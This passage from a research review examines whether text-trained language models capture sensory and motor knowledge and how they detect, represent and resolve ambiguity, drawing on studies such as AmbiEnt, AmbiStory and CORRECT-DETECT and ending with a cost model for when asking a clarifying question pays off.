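Over all fifteen pairs, the turned wheel matches people's perfectly, even though every word is in the wrong place. The other wheel has four of its six words right but a correlation of only 0.05. The method therefore tests whether a model has learned how colours relate to each other. A high score doesn't show that the model's "red" has any connection with red things, which is the problem Coelho Mollo and Millière find with relational grounding.

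Very little extra information might be needed to make that connection, though. Once "red" is in its true place, only two arrangements of the color wheel remain possible, the correct one and its mirror image. Placing "orange" correctly too rules out the mirror image.

### Early results on colour, direction and sound

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared 18 colour words in this way. Their human data came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They placed each word at the average position of its samples in a colour space where distance reflects perceived difference. They took vectors for the words from BERT and two similar text-only models, using sentences such as "the skirt is red".

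In these sentences, BERT's match with people was at most 0.24. This is low, but it was unlikely to be chance, because the match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. An older method that gives each word a single fixed vector reached 0.23, which suggests that simple patterns in which words occur together account for most of the match.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model shown a few directions could work out the others. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with labels such as "north" and "east" for its position. The models then had to label positions for directions that the examples had left out. Because a model might have memorised the usual layout of directions from the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the directions by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A person told that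 east is "north" will conclude that south is "east", and a model that has learned how directions relate should do the same.

GPT-3 chose the right direction 30% of the time in the true world and 29% in the turned ones, but only 8% when the labels were random. Picking a direction at random would give 13%. It showed the same pattern when naming colours from their numerical codes, with 23%, 21% and 11%. GPT-3 was not very good at either task, but it evidently used relations between the words instead of memorised answers. GPT-2 did no better than chance on the directions.

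Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of stimuli were. The six modalities cover only three senses, since four of them involve hearing. Correlations with people's judgements reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Even the figure for consonants is good, because the judgements of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

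The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 divided blue into a darker and a lighter colour, as Russian speakers do. But it called 46 of the 330 colour samples turquoise, while people called only 15 turquoise.

The models received each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue, and textbooks explain octaves at length. A model could therefore get many of these answers by arithmetic and reading. That supports the claim that text contains this information, but colours and musical notes are unusually easy to describe in numbers, unlike the feel of a petal.

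### Ratings of thousands of ordinary words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how models and people rated everyday words on 18 features. The models rated 5,553 words on seven features that were not directly about a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. They rated 4,442 of the same words on six sensory features (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and five motor features, which are about how much people use parts of the body such as the legs or the mouth. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, one with 829 people and the other with 3,500.

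Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May and June 2023, and also tested Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The OpenAI models at first generated objections that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much "human beings" do.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, and at 0.64 for excitement. The correlations were also fairly high for touch (0.76) and use of the hands and arms (0.66), but all four models matched people less well on the sensory and motor features overall.

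People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
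| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study's title fits three of these models much better than it fits GPT-4, which passed for 13 of the 18 features and fell far short only on hearing. Comparing the overall arrangement of the words gives a similar result. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features.

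Movement was therefore the most consistent weakness. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that people learn about movements mainly by making them. The ratings can't show whether the models had too little text about movement or whether text can't fully convey it.

Xu and colleagues also examined the effect of training on images. By their account, GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had not trained on images. They measured how closely each feature was related to sight in people's ratings. Ease of imagining something was strongly related to sight (0.69), and taste hardly at all (0.01). The more closely a feature was related to sight, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship explained 70% of the variation between features in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26%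 of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than training on images, and other evidence makes that training a doubtful explanation. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the earlier models was no greater for colour than for pitch or taste, and attributed the advantage to better training on text. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Larger models do better in general. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), for instance, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came closer to people's sensory ratings than GPT-3.5 did.

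### Whether a poor rating means missing knowledge

A model can rate words badly for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, began with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its arrangement of English words by sensory and motor features matched people's with a score of only 0.19. Its ratings for sight were the worst, with a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so training on images hadn't been enough to produce good visual ratings.

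Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on people's ratings of other words, which raised the match to 0.72. For example, its ratings for "shouter" were at first much the same for every sense and body part, but after this training they were high for hearing and the mouth. The training gave the model only numerical ratings from people who had senses, with no new sensory input.

The model might have learned new facts about the senses from these ratings, or it might have known most of them already and learned how people use the rating scale. Two results suggest that existing knowledge played a large part. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for English motor features also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training in a question-and-answer format barely helped with ratings, which also suggests that the form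 of the task matters a lot.

The format of a test can also hide a model's weakness. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts. The models differed greatly from people when listing a concept's properties, but much less when rating the concept. A model may therefore rate the bodily or emotional side of a concept much as people do and still not mention it unprompted. Resolving ambiguity in conversation is probably closer to listing, since the listener has to think of the relevant property without help.

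### What people born blind know about sight

British philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries expected people born blind to have very different concepts from sighted people. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested this with 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people. Each participant judged the similarity of about 2,000 pairs of verbs over six to eight hours. The researchers then compared both groups with a separate group of sighted people.

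For verbs of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation with the separate group was 0.81 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "sparkle", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Blind people distinguished brief looks from long ones, and steady light from flickering light. Bedny and colleagues doubt that blind people were only repeating word associations, partly because they also define and use such words sensibly. For example, one blind woman explained that you could sit in a rocking chair "and not notice the color of it at all".

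Blind people's knowledge of colour varies more. Some blind adults arrange colour words in the same wheel as sighted people, while others arrange them very differently. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, describes a study in which about half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Knowledge of size can have gaps too. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which both blind and sighted people knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

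The same paper reports that early-blind and sighted people gave similar ratings of how strongly words are associated with sight. Xu and colleagues asked models for the same kind of ratings. Since a person can evidently give good ratings without ever having seen anything, a good score from a model is evidence of knowledge about sight, and the lack of eyes is not enough to explain a poor one.

A model's situation is still quite different from a blind person's. Blind people have touch, hearing and a body, and they learn words by talking to people who respond to them. They also learn from far less language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the text used to train a model like GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. The studies of blindness show that people can learn a great deal about a sense they lack, but they can't show how much a learner with no senses could learn.

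### Reasoning about objects and their uses

Much of what people know about objects comes from reasoning about what the objects are for. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book or fruit sweets, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. People don't memorise how many colours an instruction manual has, so participants had to work out an answer.

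The answers of 19 people born blind correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind people often explained their answers by the maker's purpose, such as using colours to attract a child's attention, while sighted people sometimes mentioned a book they owned. The answers of GPT-4, in a version that Hauptman and colleagues describe as text-only, correlated with those of both groups at about 0.5. Like both groups, it gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", which shows how easily a model can copy how sighted people talk about experience.

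The researchers also looked at the difference in colour between paired objects, such as the two books. On this measure, GPT-4 resembled blind people (0.60) more than sighted people (0.23, too low to distinguish from chance). It may have come closer to the reasoning blind people use than to the visual memories that help sighted people, but the comparison used only 30 pairs.

Judging what an unusual object could be used for requires reasoning from its properties to a purpose. Bisk and colleagues, for example, ask whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee. A model could encode that people use their hands with plates, and so do well on Xu and colleagues' ratings, without inferring that the ceramic one would break when it landed. But it could also infer this by combining written facts about ceramics, weight and throwing, as Hauptman and colleagues' blind participants combined facts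 about books and children. A wrong answer would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could come from poor reasoning as easily as from a lack of physical experience with plates.

### How written language looks and sounds

Text has sensory properties, because people see its letters and can hear its rhymes. In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) introduced the H-Test, a set of ten tasks that tests whether models have learned these properties. The name comes from an exchange in which a model correctly described the letter H as two upright lines joined by a horizontal one, but then wrongly answered that its top and bottom halves would not match if it were folded along its horizontal axis.

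In each task, the model receives 50 examples divided into two groups and has to decide which group a new example belongs to. In one task, the sentences in the first group end in "ly". In another, they repeat a word, as in "fast fast". Lee and Lim don't reveal the rule, because a model that knew it could apply memorised facts such as "E is a vowel". The people they tested got everything right, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

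| Model | Average on the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% |
| Claude 2 | 62% |
| GPT-4o (released 2024) | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus (released 2024) | 76% |

Neither more examples nor reasoning in writing before answering helped the older models. GPT-3.5 didn't improve even after further training on 1,000 examples of each task. Lee and Lim concluded that models trained only on language can't easily learn this aspect of language. They couldn't explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so much better. Both accept images, but LLaVA, an open model with image input added, scored only 55%.

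The H-Test is weaker evidence about the senses than it appears, because most of its tasks don't require them. A few lines of code could check for capital letters or palindromes. Models have difficulty with spelling partly because they receive text as tokens, which are often whole words, instead of letters. But tokens don't explain the failures with repeated words, because a repeated word usually produces repeated tokens. The models had all the information they needed for that task and still failed to find the rule. In the "ends in punctuation" task, people noticed how the sentences looked, while one model searched for a pattern in what they meant. Its explanation for its wrong answer was that a park suggests tranquillity.

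Lee and Lim's "letter geometry" questions are closer to a test of visual imagination. In one, the model must work out what a "u" would look like with an upside-down copy of itself underneath, and the answer is an H. Most models scored near the 25% expected from guessing, though GPT-4o did about 15 percentage points better than GPT-3.5. The best models in these tests date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model released in 2026 could do.

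### Sensory knowledge or the present scene

Sensory knowledge helps resolve ambiguity mainly by connecting readings to things. "It's a bit sharp" means something different when said of a knife, a cheese or a musical note. A text-only model can easily learn these connections because people often write about sharp knives and sharp cheese. It can't learn from text how the cheese tastes, but to choose the right reading it only needs information about whether there is a knife, a cheese or a violin in the room.

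The same is true of the light box. If all the boxes beside the van are brown, the speaker probably means weight. If one is white and the rest are black, colour becomes more likely. Someone who has carried boxes for years couldn't tell which was meant from hearing only the five words over the telephone, but a model that had read a description of the boxes might choose well. A blind dinner guest who has heard the host uncork a bottle will also pass the wine glasses, while a sighted stranger reading "Pass me the glasses" in another city has to guess. Understanding everyday requests like these probably depends more on knowing the situation than on having a particular sense.

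Instructions about movement may be an exception. "Tighten the lid" and "hold the egg firmly" each have one clear reading but are underspecified, because they leave out how much force to use. People judge the force from having handled jars and eggs, which takes the motor knowledge that Xu and colleagues found hardest to recover from text. A robot holding the egg has to get the force right, whereas a chatbot explaining a recipe can usually leave it to the cook.

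## Whether models represent more than one reading

When a model takes "Pass me the light box" to be about weight, this doesn't show whether it has any trace of the reading about colour. It will need that reading if the speaker adds "No, the white one". Researchers have tested four abilities, and a model can have one of them without the others.

| Ability | How researchers test it | What success looks like for "the light box" |
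|---|---|---|
| Preferring the reading people prefer | Offer two paraphrases and ask which is likelier | The model picks weight if most people do |
| Judging that two readings are possible | Ask whether the phrase is ambiguous, or whether it could mean each thing | The model answers yes |
| Stating both | Ask for a rewording of each reading | The model writes "the box that isn't heavy" and "the pale box" |
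| Holding graded expectations | Measure the probability of different continuations, or ask for a rating of each reading | The model gives some probability to both "It won't hurt your back" and "It's the white one" |

Researchers usually test the first three by asking the model questions. They can also test the last by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, without asking about ambiguity. The two methods often give different results.

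### The cat and the car

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a test built around ambiguous sentences, which developers of language tests used to leave out. AmbiEnt has 1,645 pairs of English sentences. For each pair, a reader decides whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous and have more than one right answer.

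One pair of sentences is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car". The second sentence is false if the speaker of the first is breaking bad news, but open (it could be true or false) if the speaker is only worried. Of nine people who had to give a single answer, seven chose "open" and two chose "false". All nine chose "open" when the researchers changed "I'm afraid" to "I'm worried", and all nine chose "false" when they changed it to "I'm sorry to share that".

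Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement among people rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the sentences had only one reading, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the apparent disagreement had therefore come from ambiguity in the sentences.

People also accepted 97% of the linguists' rewordings as possible interpretations, but they accepted 47% of the distractors too. Liu and colleagues made the distractors by machine-translating each sentence into Yoruba and back, which can leave the meaning almost intact, so some were probably fair paraphrases. Even so, people may have accepted some of the linguists' rewordings only because they were inclined to say yes.

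GPT-4 did much worse when it had to write the readings itself. On a sample of 50 pairs, a majority of three judges had to accept each of its rewordings and agree with the answer it gave for each. It passed on 32% of the pairs, compared with 90% for the dataset's own rewordings. The 90% doesn't show how well ordinary readers would do, because two linguistics students had worked on most of the entries and one of the researchers had then revised them. Nobody asked other people to write the readings from scratch.

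The 32% may also overstate how well models recognize ambiguity. One of the test sentences was "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams". Following his dreams could be either her advice or his reason for ignoring it. ChatGPT repeated the sentence twice, adding once that he therefore follows his dreams and once that he therefore does not. Each addition forces a different reading, so a judge can accept it, but ChatGPT never identified what was ambiguous.

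Liu and colleagues also had models mark statements about each sentence as true or false, such as that it "may mean" or "can only mean" a given reading. GPT-4 got 63% right, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it accepted that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

### Measuring expectations

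To test expectations without asking a question, Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 continuations of a reworded sentence *d*, such as the one that begins "I'm worried". They then checked how much less probable the model found those continuations after the ambiguous sentence *a*:

$$D = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log_2\frac{P(c_j \mid d)}{P(c_j \mid a)}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is one continuation, and *D* estimates the average loss in bits. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two readings of "I'm afraid", worry and bad news. Every continuation that fits worry then has at least half the probability it would have under that reading alone, so the true average loss can't exceed 1 bit. If worry has an eighth of the weight, the limit is 3 bits. If the model gives worry no weight, there is no limit.

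A model passed on a sentence if it lost less probability on every real reading than on a distractor, which was the same sentence with one noun changed, such as "school" to "library". Flan-T5, an open model from Google, passed on 81% of the sentences and GPT-3 on 76%, compared with 33% for guessing. But when these models had to state the readings, Flan-T5 got none right and GPT-3 got 2% right. The distractor test could not include GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities it requires.

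The criterion for passing was lenient. Changing a noun can change the topic, so a model could pass without representing the ambiguity, because continuations about a school fit a sentence about a school.

In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) set a harder test of expectations. Their dataset, DUST, pairs 2,123 underspecified sentences with more specific versions, such as "Don't spend too much" with "Don't spend too much cash". DUST also includes ambiguous sentences, because they treat ambiguity as a kind of underspecification.

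They first put each pair into a text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified, then swapped the labels. A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the correctly labelled text. Mistral 7B did best, passing 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Llama 2 and 53% for GPT-2. Guessing would give 50%. A specific version usually has more words, so a model might get some of these right from length alone.

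The other experiment used sentences like "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag", followed by either "Andrei had a yellow bag" or "Danny had a yellow bag". A model that represents both readings should assign the two continuations about equal probability. After an unambiguous version, such as "Andrei looked at Danny while holding a yellow bag", it should strongly favour one. Wildenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in how strongly the models favoured one continuation after ambiguous and unambiguous sentences.

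These results don't establish that the models had settled on one reading, because the models also did badly on the clear sentences. Without a linking phrase like "That is", only the smaller Llama 2 chose the right continuation significantly more often than chance. If a model can't identify who has the bag in the clear version, its results on the ambiguous version are little evidence of how it handles ambiguity. An even split may also be too strict a standard, since people have default readings and might not meet it themselves. All the models were small and none was newer than 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

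### The reading most people prefer

Choosing the usual reading is easier for models. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues tested sentences like "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024). The grammar allows one shared burger, but people imagine many. "Every conference attendee attended a networking event" has the same structure, but most people imagine a single event because they know that people usually share events and not burgers.

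The researchers gave models and people 153 such sentences, each with two statements, one for each reading, and asked which statement was more likely. GPT-4 chose the majority's reading 98% of the time, compared with 90% for individual people. GPT-4 still scored 75% when the researchers removed the sentence, so some of its accuracy came from the statements themselves. It scored 96% on a larger set of 837 sentences, though it had written many of those itself.

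Kamath and colleagues then chose sentences without a strong preference, such as "Bachi usually meets two professors". One possible continuation is "He likes those two professors", which needs the same two each time. Another is "It's a different pair each time". They compared the ambiguous sentence *S* with a similar control sentence *S<sub>c</sub>* that allowed only the first continuation, *F*<sub>1</sub>, and not the second, *F*<sub>2</sub>. A model that registers the extra reading of *S* should satisfy

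$$\frac{P(F_1 \mid S)}{P(F_2 \mid S)} < \frac{P(F_1 \mid S_c)}{P(F_2 \mid S_c)}$$

For example, using invented numbers, *F*<sub>1</sub> might be 3 times as probable as *F*<sub>2</sub> after the ambiguous sentence and 60 times as probable after the control. On a set of 110 sentences, a version of GPT-3.5 satisfied the inequality 90% of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so 92% of the time.

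Kamath and colleagues also tested a sample of these sentences in the true-or-false format that Liu and colleagues had used. The same Llama 2 model scored 51%, and GPT-4 scored 64%. Since the sentences came from the same set as before, the method must explain much of the gap between the two studies.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that a model can be sensitive to an ambiguity without being able to report it reliably. To answer a question about what a sentence "can only mean", a model has to reason about the sentence as well as understand it. Similarly, people sometimes laugh at a pun and then struggle to explain it.

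A model can also pass the probability test while representing only one reading. If it represented the ambiguous sentence only as "a different pair each time", it would still satisfy the inequality, because it would assign *F*<sub>2</sub> a high probability after that sentence and a low one after the control. Passing the test therefore shows that a model distinguishes the two sentences, but not that it represents both readings of the ambiguous one. The correlation between the GPT-3.5 model's scores and people's ratings is better evidence of graded expectations, though it is only moderate (0.48 on the larger set).

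Models do not always do well on probability measures, either. In DUST, they did better when the text mentioned underspecification than when the researchers only compared continuations. DUST required a model's preference to weaken for ambiguous sentences, while Kamath and colleagues required only a shift in one direction. Readers therefore need to know what counted as a pass to interpret a result from either method.

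Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared English with Chinese. Most theories hold that in Chinese, a sentence like "Every child climbed a tree" has only the reading that follows the word order. The study measured how probable each model rated a sentence after a story that fitted one reading or the other. Most models rated sentences like "Every child climbed a tree" more probable after the story with a different tree for each child, which is also the reading people prefer. For sentences like "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which a single child climbed all the trees, but the models that showed a clear preference rated the sentence more probable after the story with several children.

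Sentences like "A child climbed every tree" are the better test of whether a model has a second reading. If no child climbed them all, the sentence is false on the word-order reading, so accepting it requires the other one. "Every child climbed a tree" is true even when they all climbed the same tree, so accepting it after such a story doesn't require a second reading. The models therefore differed from people on the more informative sentences. They were BERT, GPT-2 and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so the result may not hold for larger models.

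### Pronouns and plurals

A listener has to recognise ambiguity without seeing it where there is none. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities with 1,930 sentences about pairs of people. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is almost certainly Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman.

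The table shows how often each answered with the expected person for clear sentences and how often each detected the ambiguity in ambiguous ones.

| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences resolved | Ambiguities detected |
|---|---|---|
| People, with "probably" counting as resolved | 77% | 78% |
| People, with only "definitely" counting as resolved | 51% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, given only the sentence and question | 88% | 23% |
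| GPT-4o, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, told to wait and check whether the ambiguity can be resolved | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 86% | 6% |
| o3, told it may answer "Ambiguous" | 42% | 73% |

Shore and colleagues conclude that the models can resolve clear sentences or detect ambiguous ones but not do both at once, while people balance the two well. Their 77% figure for people makes the human advantage look larger than it is, because an answer like "probably Matthew" counted both as resolving a clear sentence and as detecting an ambiguous one. If "probably" counts as doubt in both cases, people resolved 51% of the clear sentences, not far above GPT-4o's 42%.

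Better evidence of a difference comes from asking models and people to choose from the same five answers, ranging from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other. When a sentence was ambiguous, people moved towards the middle of the scale, while GPT-4o moved only slightly and Llama 3.1 hardly at all. The models' choices also depended on whether the sentence was about men or women, which should have been irrelevant. On this scale, GPT-4o gave the expected "definitely" answer for 52% of clear sentences about men and 35% of those about women, compared with 53% and 49% for people.

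The instructions that got GPT-4o to report ambiguous pronouns had little effect in a small retest on 62 ambiguous items from AmbiEnt. GPT-4o was told it could answer "Ambiguous" but never did so when it should have. A prompt to stop and consider the context raised the rate only to 21%. Its skill with pronouns evidently didn't carry over to other kinds of ambiguity. The next section covers asking about an ambiguity, which is separate from detecting one.

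Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, used a sentence whose pronoun can refer to something the sentence doesn't mention. If an engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London, "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. In earlier experiments, people favoured the train.

Dang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their answers depended heavily on the question:

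- Asked to list everything "it" could refer to, Qwen2.5 named both parts half the time, while Aya Expanse consistently named one. Both models rarely mentioned the combined object.
- Given a multiple-choice question, they almost never chose "any of the above".
- Asked whether "it" was ambiguous, they said yes every time. This wasn't just a habit of agreeing, because they correctly called 98% of simple pronouns unambiguous.
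- Asked whether "it" could be the train, they said yes about 60% of the time. But they said so nearly as often when the engineer had detached the engine, so mentioning the train may have suggested the answer.

The combined object was missing from the lists, but when the text ended "and sent the", Qwen2.5 gave it an average probability of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the likelier part. When the engineer had detached the engine instead, the probabilities were 0.05 for the combined object and 0.21 for the part. The model had apparently inferred that attaching things makes a new thing, though this doesn't show that it would take "it" to mean the train. Nobody gave people the same questions, and they might not have listed the train unprompted either.

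### Ratings from 1 to 5

In *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, meanings of ambiguous words in stories, because a yes-or-no question can't capture a reading that is possible but unlikely. A 1 meant that the meaning was impossible, a 3 that it was one of several equally plausible meanings, and a 5 that it was the only plausible one. Each story has three opening sentences, a sentence with the ambiguous word and, in most versions, an ending that favours one meaning. At least five people rated each meaning in each version.

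In one story, a man rehearses every night for a big stage. The story continues, "In front of the large audience, table set, he waited for his cue", and ends with him ready to play snooker. People rated the meaning "billiards stick" for "cue" at 2.8 on average, so they hadn't dropped the meaning "signal to begin" after reading the ending. GPT-4o rated "billiards stick" at 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rated it at 5, apparently because of the word "snooker".

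People disagreed a good deal, with agreement of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In about a sixth of the cases used to develop and test systems, one person rated a meaning 1 and another rated the same meaning in the same story 5.

SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, used the dataset for a task in January 2026. Teams had to predict people's ratings, and the organisers scored them on rank correlation and accuracy. Rank correlation measured how closely the order of items by a system's ratings matched their order by people's average ratings. Accuracy was the share of predictions within one standard deviation of people's average, or within 1 point if the standard deviation was less than 1.

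Islam and Erana (2026), in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, give the example of five people who rate a meaning 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. Predictions of 2, 3 and 4 fall within one standard deviation of the average, so they count as correct, even though nobody gave a 2 or a 3. A prediction of 1 counts as wrong despite matching two of the five ratings.

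| | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 4 every time | 56% | none |
| o3 (tested 2025) | 76% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shown four examples (tested 2025) | 82% | 0.77 |
| Islam and Erana's entry, fourth place (2026) | 88% | 0.83 |
| The best-matching person in each group of raters | 89% | 0.83 |
| SRCB, the winning entry (2026) | 93% | 0.86 |

The figures for people come from comparing each rater with the others who rated the same items, then averaging the best score from each group. The winning entry therefore predicted the group's ratings better than even unusually typical people did. Its target was easier in one respect, because each person was compared with only a few others, whose average is less stable than the full group's.

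Entries that relied on GPT-4o alone did worse. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73, and *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.75, both with an accuracy of about 80%. Sumanathilaka and colleagues found that models easily reproduced the ratings when people agreed, but struggled with the items that matter most for ambiguity, those on which people were divided.

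Islam and Erana dealt with this by giving six models three different prompts each and averaging all the answers. Adding four more models after the competition raised their accuracy to 92% and their correlation to 0.85. Even the average of their three weakest models did about as well as the best single model on the development data.

Averaging ratings across models predicts human ratings well, but the average is weaker evidence about what any one model represents. If one model gives "billiards stick" a 5 and another gives it a 1, their average is 3, the rating for an open ambiguity, although neither model rated it that way. A human average of 3 can likewise come from readers who are all undecided or from two groups confident in opposite interpretations.

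Islam and Erana also found that most models did better when one prompt included both meanings than when they rated each alone, although the average gain was small. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score. A model rating one meaning may not give the alternative enough weight unless the prompt includes it.

These results fit the view that text carries enough information to choose a reading from context. They count against the prediction that models would choose between readings less reliably than people, at least for short written stories and scope ambiguities. There is much weaker evidence that a single model can detect that a sentence has two readings and report this when it should.

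### Legal meaning and disputed labels

For many purposes, the likeliest reading is all anyone needs. It isn't enough when a decision depends on whether another reasonable reading exists.

American judges often interpret a law or contract by the ordinary meaning of its words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a dispute over an insurance policy, one question was whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered yes, and he suggested in a separate opinion that language models might help courts with such questions. But a court can't learn from that answer how many ordinary readers would have said no. This can matter because American courts often resolve a real ambiguity in an insurance policy in favour of the customer.

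Asking a model whether the word is ambiguous wouldn't settle the matter. When the prompt was reworded, GPT-4o went from detecting 23% of ambiguous pronouns to detecting nearly all of them, but it almost stopped resolving the clear ones. Lawyers on opposite sides could each find a question that produced the answer they wanted. The model's ratings of each reading would be more useful, provided somebody had checked them against ordinary readers' ratings. AmbiStory couldn't provide that check because its raters were mainly in the UK and judged short stories rather than insurance policies.

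If a platform has a model label posts as "hateful" or "misleading", people may disagree about a post because they disagree about what the label should cover. A model that gives each post one label applies one interpretation without anyone discussing which to use. Gur-Arieh and co-authors call this "ambiguity collapse". A human moderator may also apply a disputed term in only one way, but other moderators can apply it differently, so the disagreement stays visible. If one model labels everything, the same interpretation applies to every post.

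Averaging wouldn't solve this, even if it worked well for the stories. If half of a community considers a post hateful and half doesn't, an average score hides the disagreement that the platform needs to know about.

A system can instead give more than one label, and Liu and colleagues trained a small model to do this. They tested it on 200 political claims that fact-checkers had examined. Another model paraphrased each claim five times, and they flagged a claim as ambiguous if their model gave more than one label for whether the claim implied any one of its paraphrases. One flagged claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before they can seek parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest.

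The method flagged 89% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. Only about one in eight of the claims it flagged came from that group, though Liu and colleagues found that many of the others were also ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned. A platform could have people review flagged claims, but with this method they would have a lot to read.

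## Whether models notice missing context and ask for it

A listener who is unsure what "Pass me the glasses" means can guess or ask. Asking isn't always better, because it takes up both people's time, and an assistant that asks about everything isn't much help.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the listener's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking. If the reply to the question would settle the matter, the listener should ask when

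$$pL > c$$

If a wrong guess is ten times as bad as asking a question, it is better to ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 10%. A reader who knows only that the people had just sat down to eat has a 20% chance of being wrong about the glasses, so the reader should ask. A diner who can see the table has a 5% chance of being wrong, so she should pass the wine glasses without asking.

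Whether to ask depends as much on the harm a wrong guess would do as on the chance of making one. If a wrong guess would wipe a company's files, and that is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask a question, it is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%. If the speaker would only have to say "No, the other ones", a mistake is about as much trouble as a question, and the listener may as well guess and wait to be corrected.

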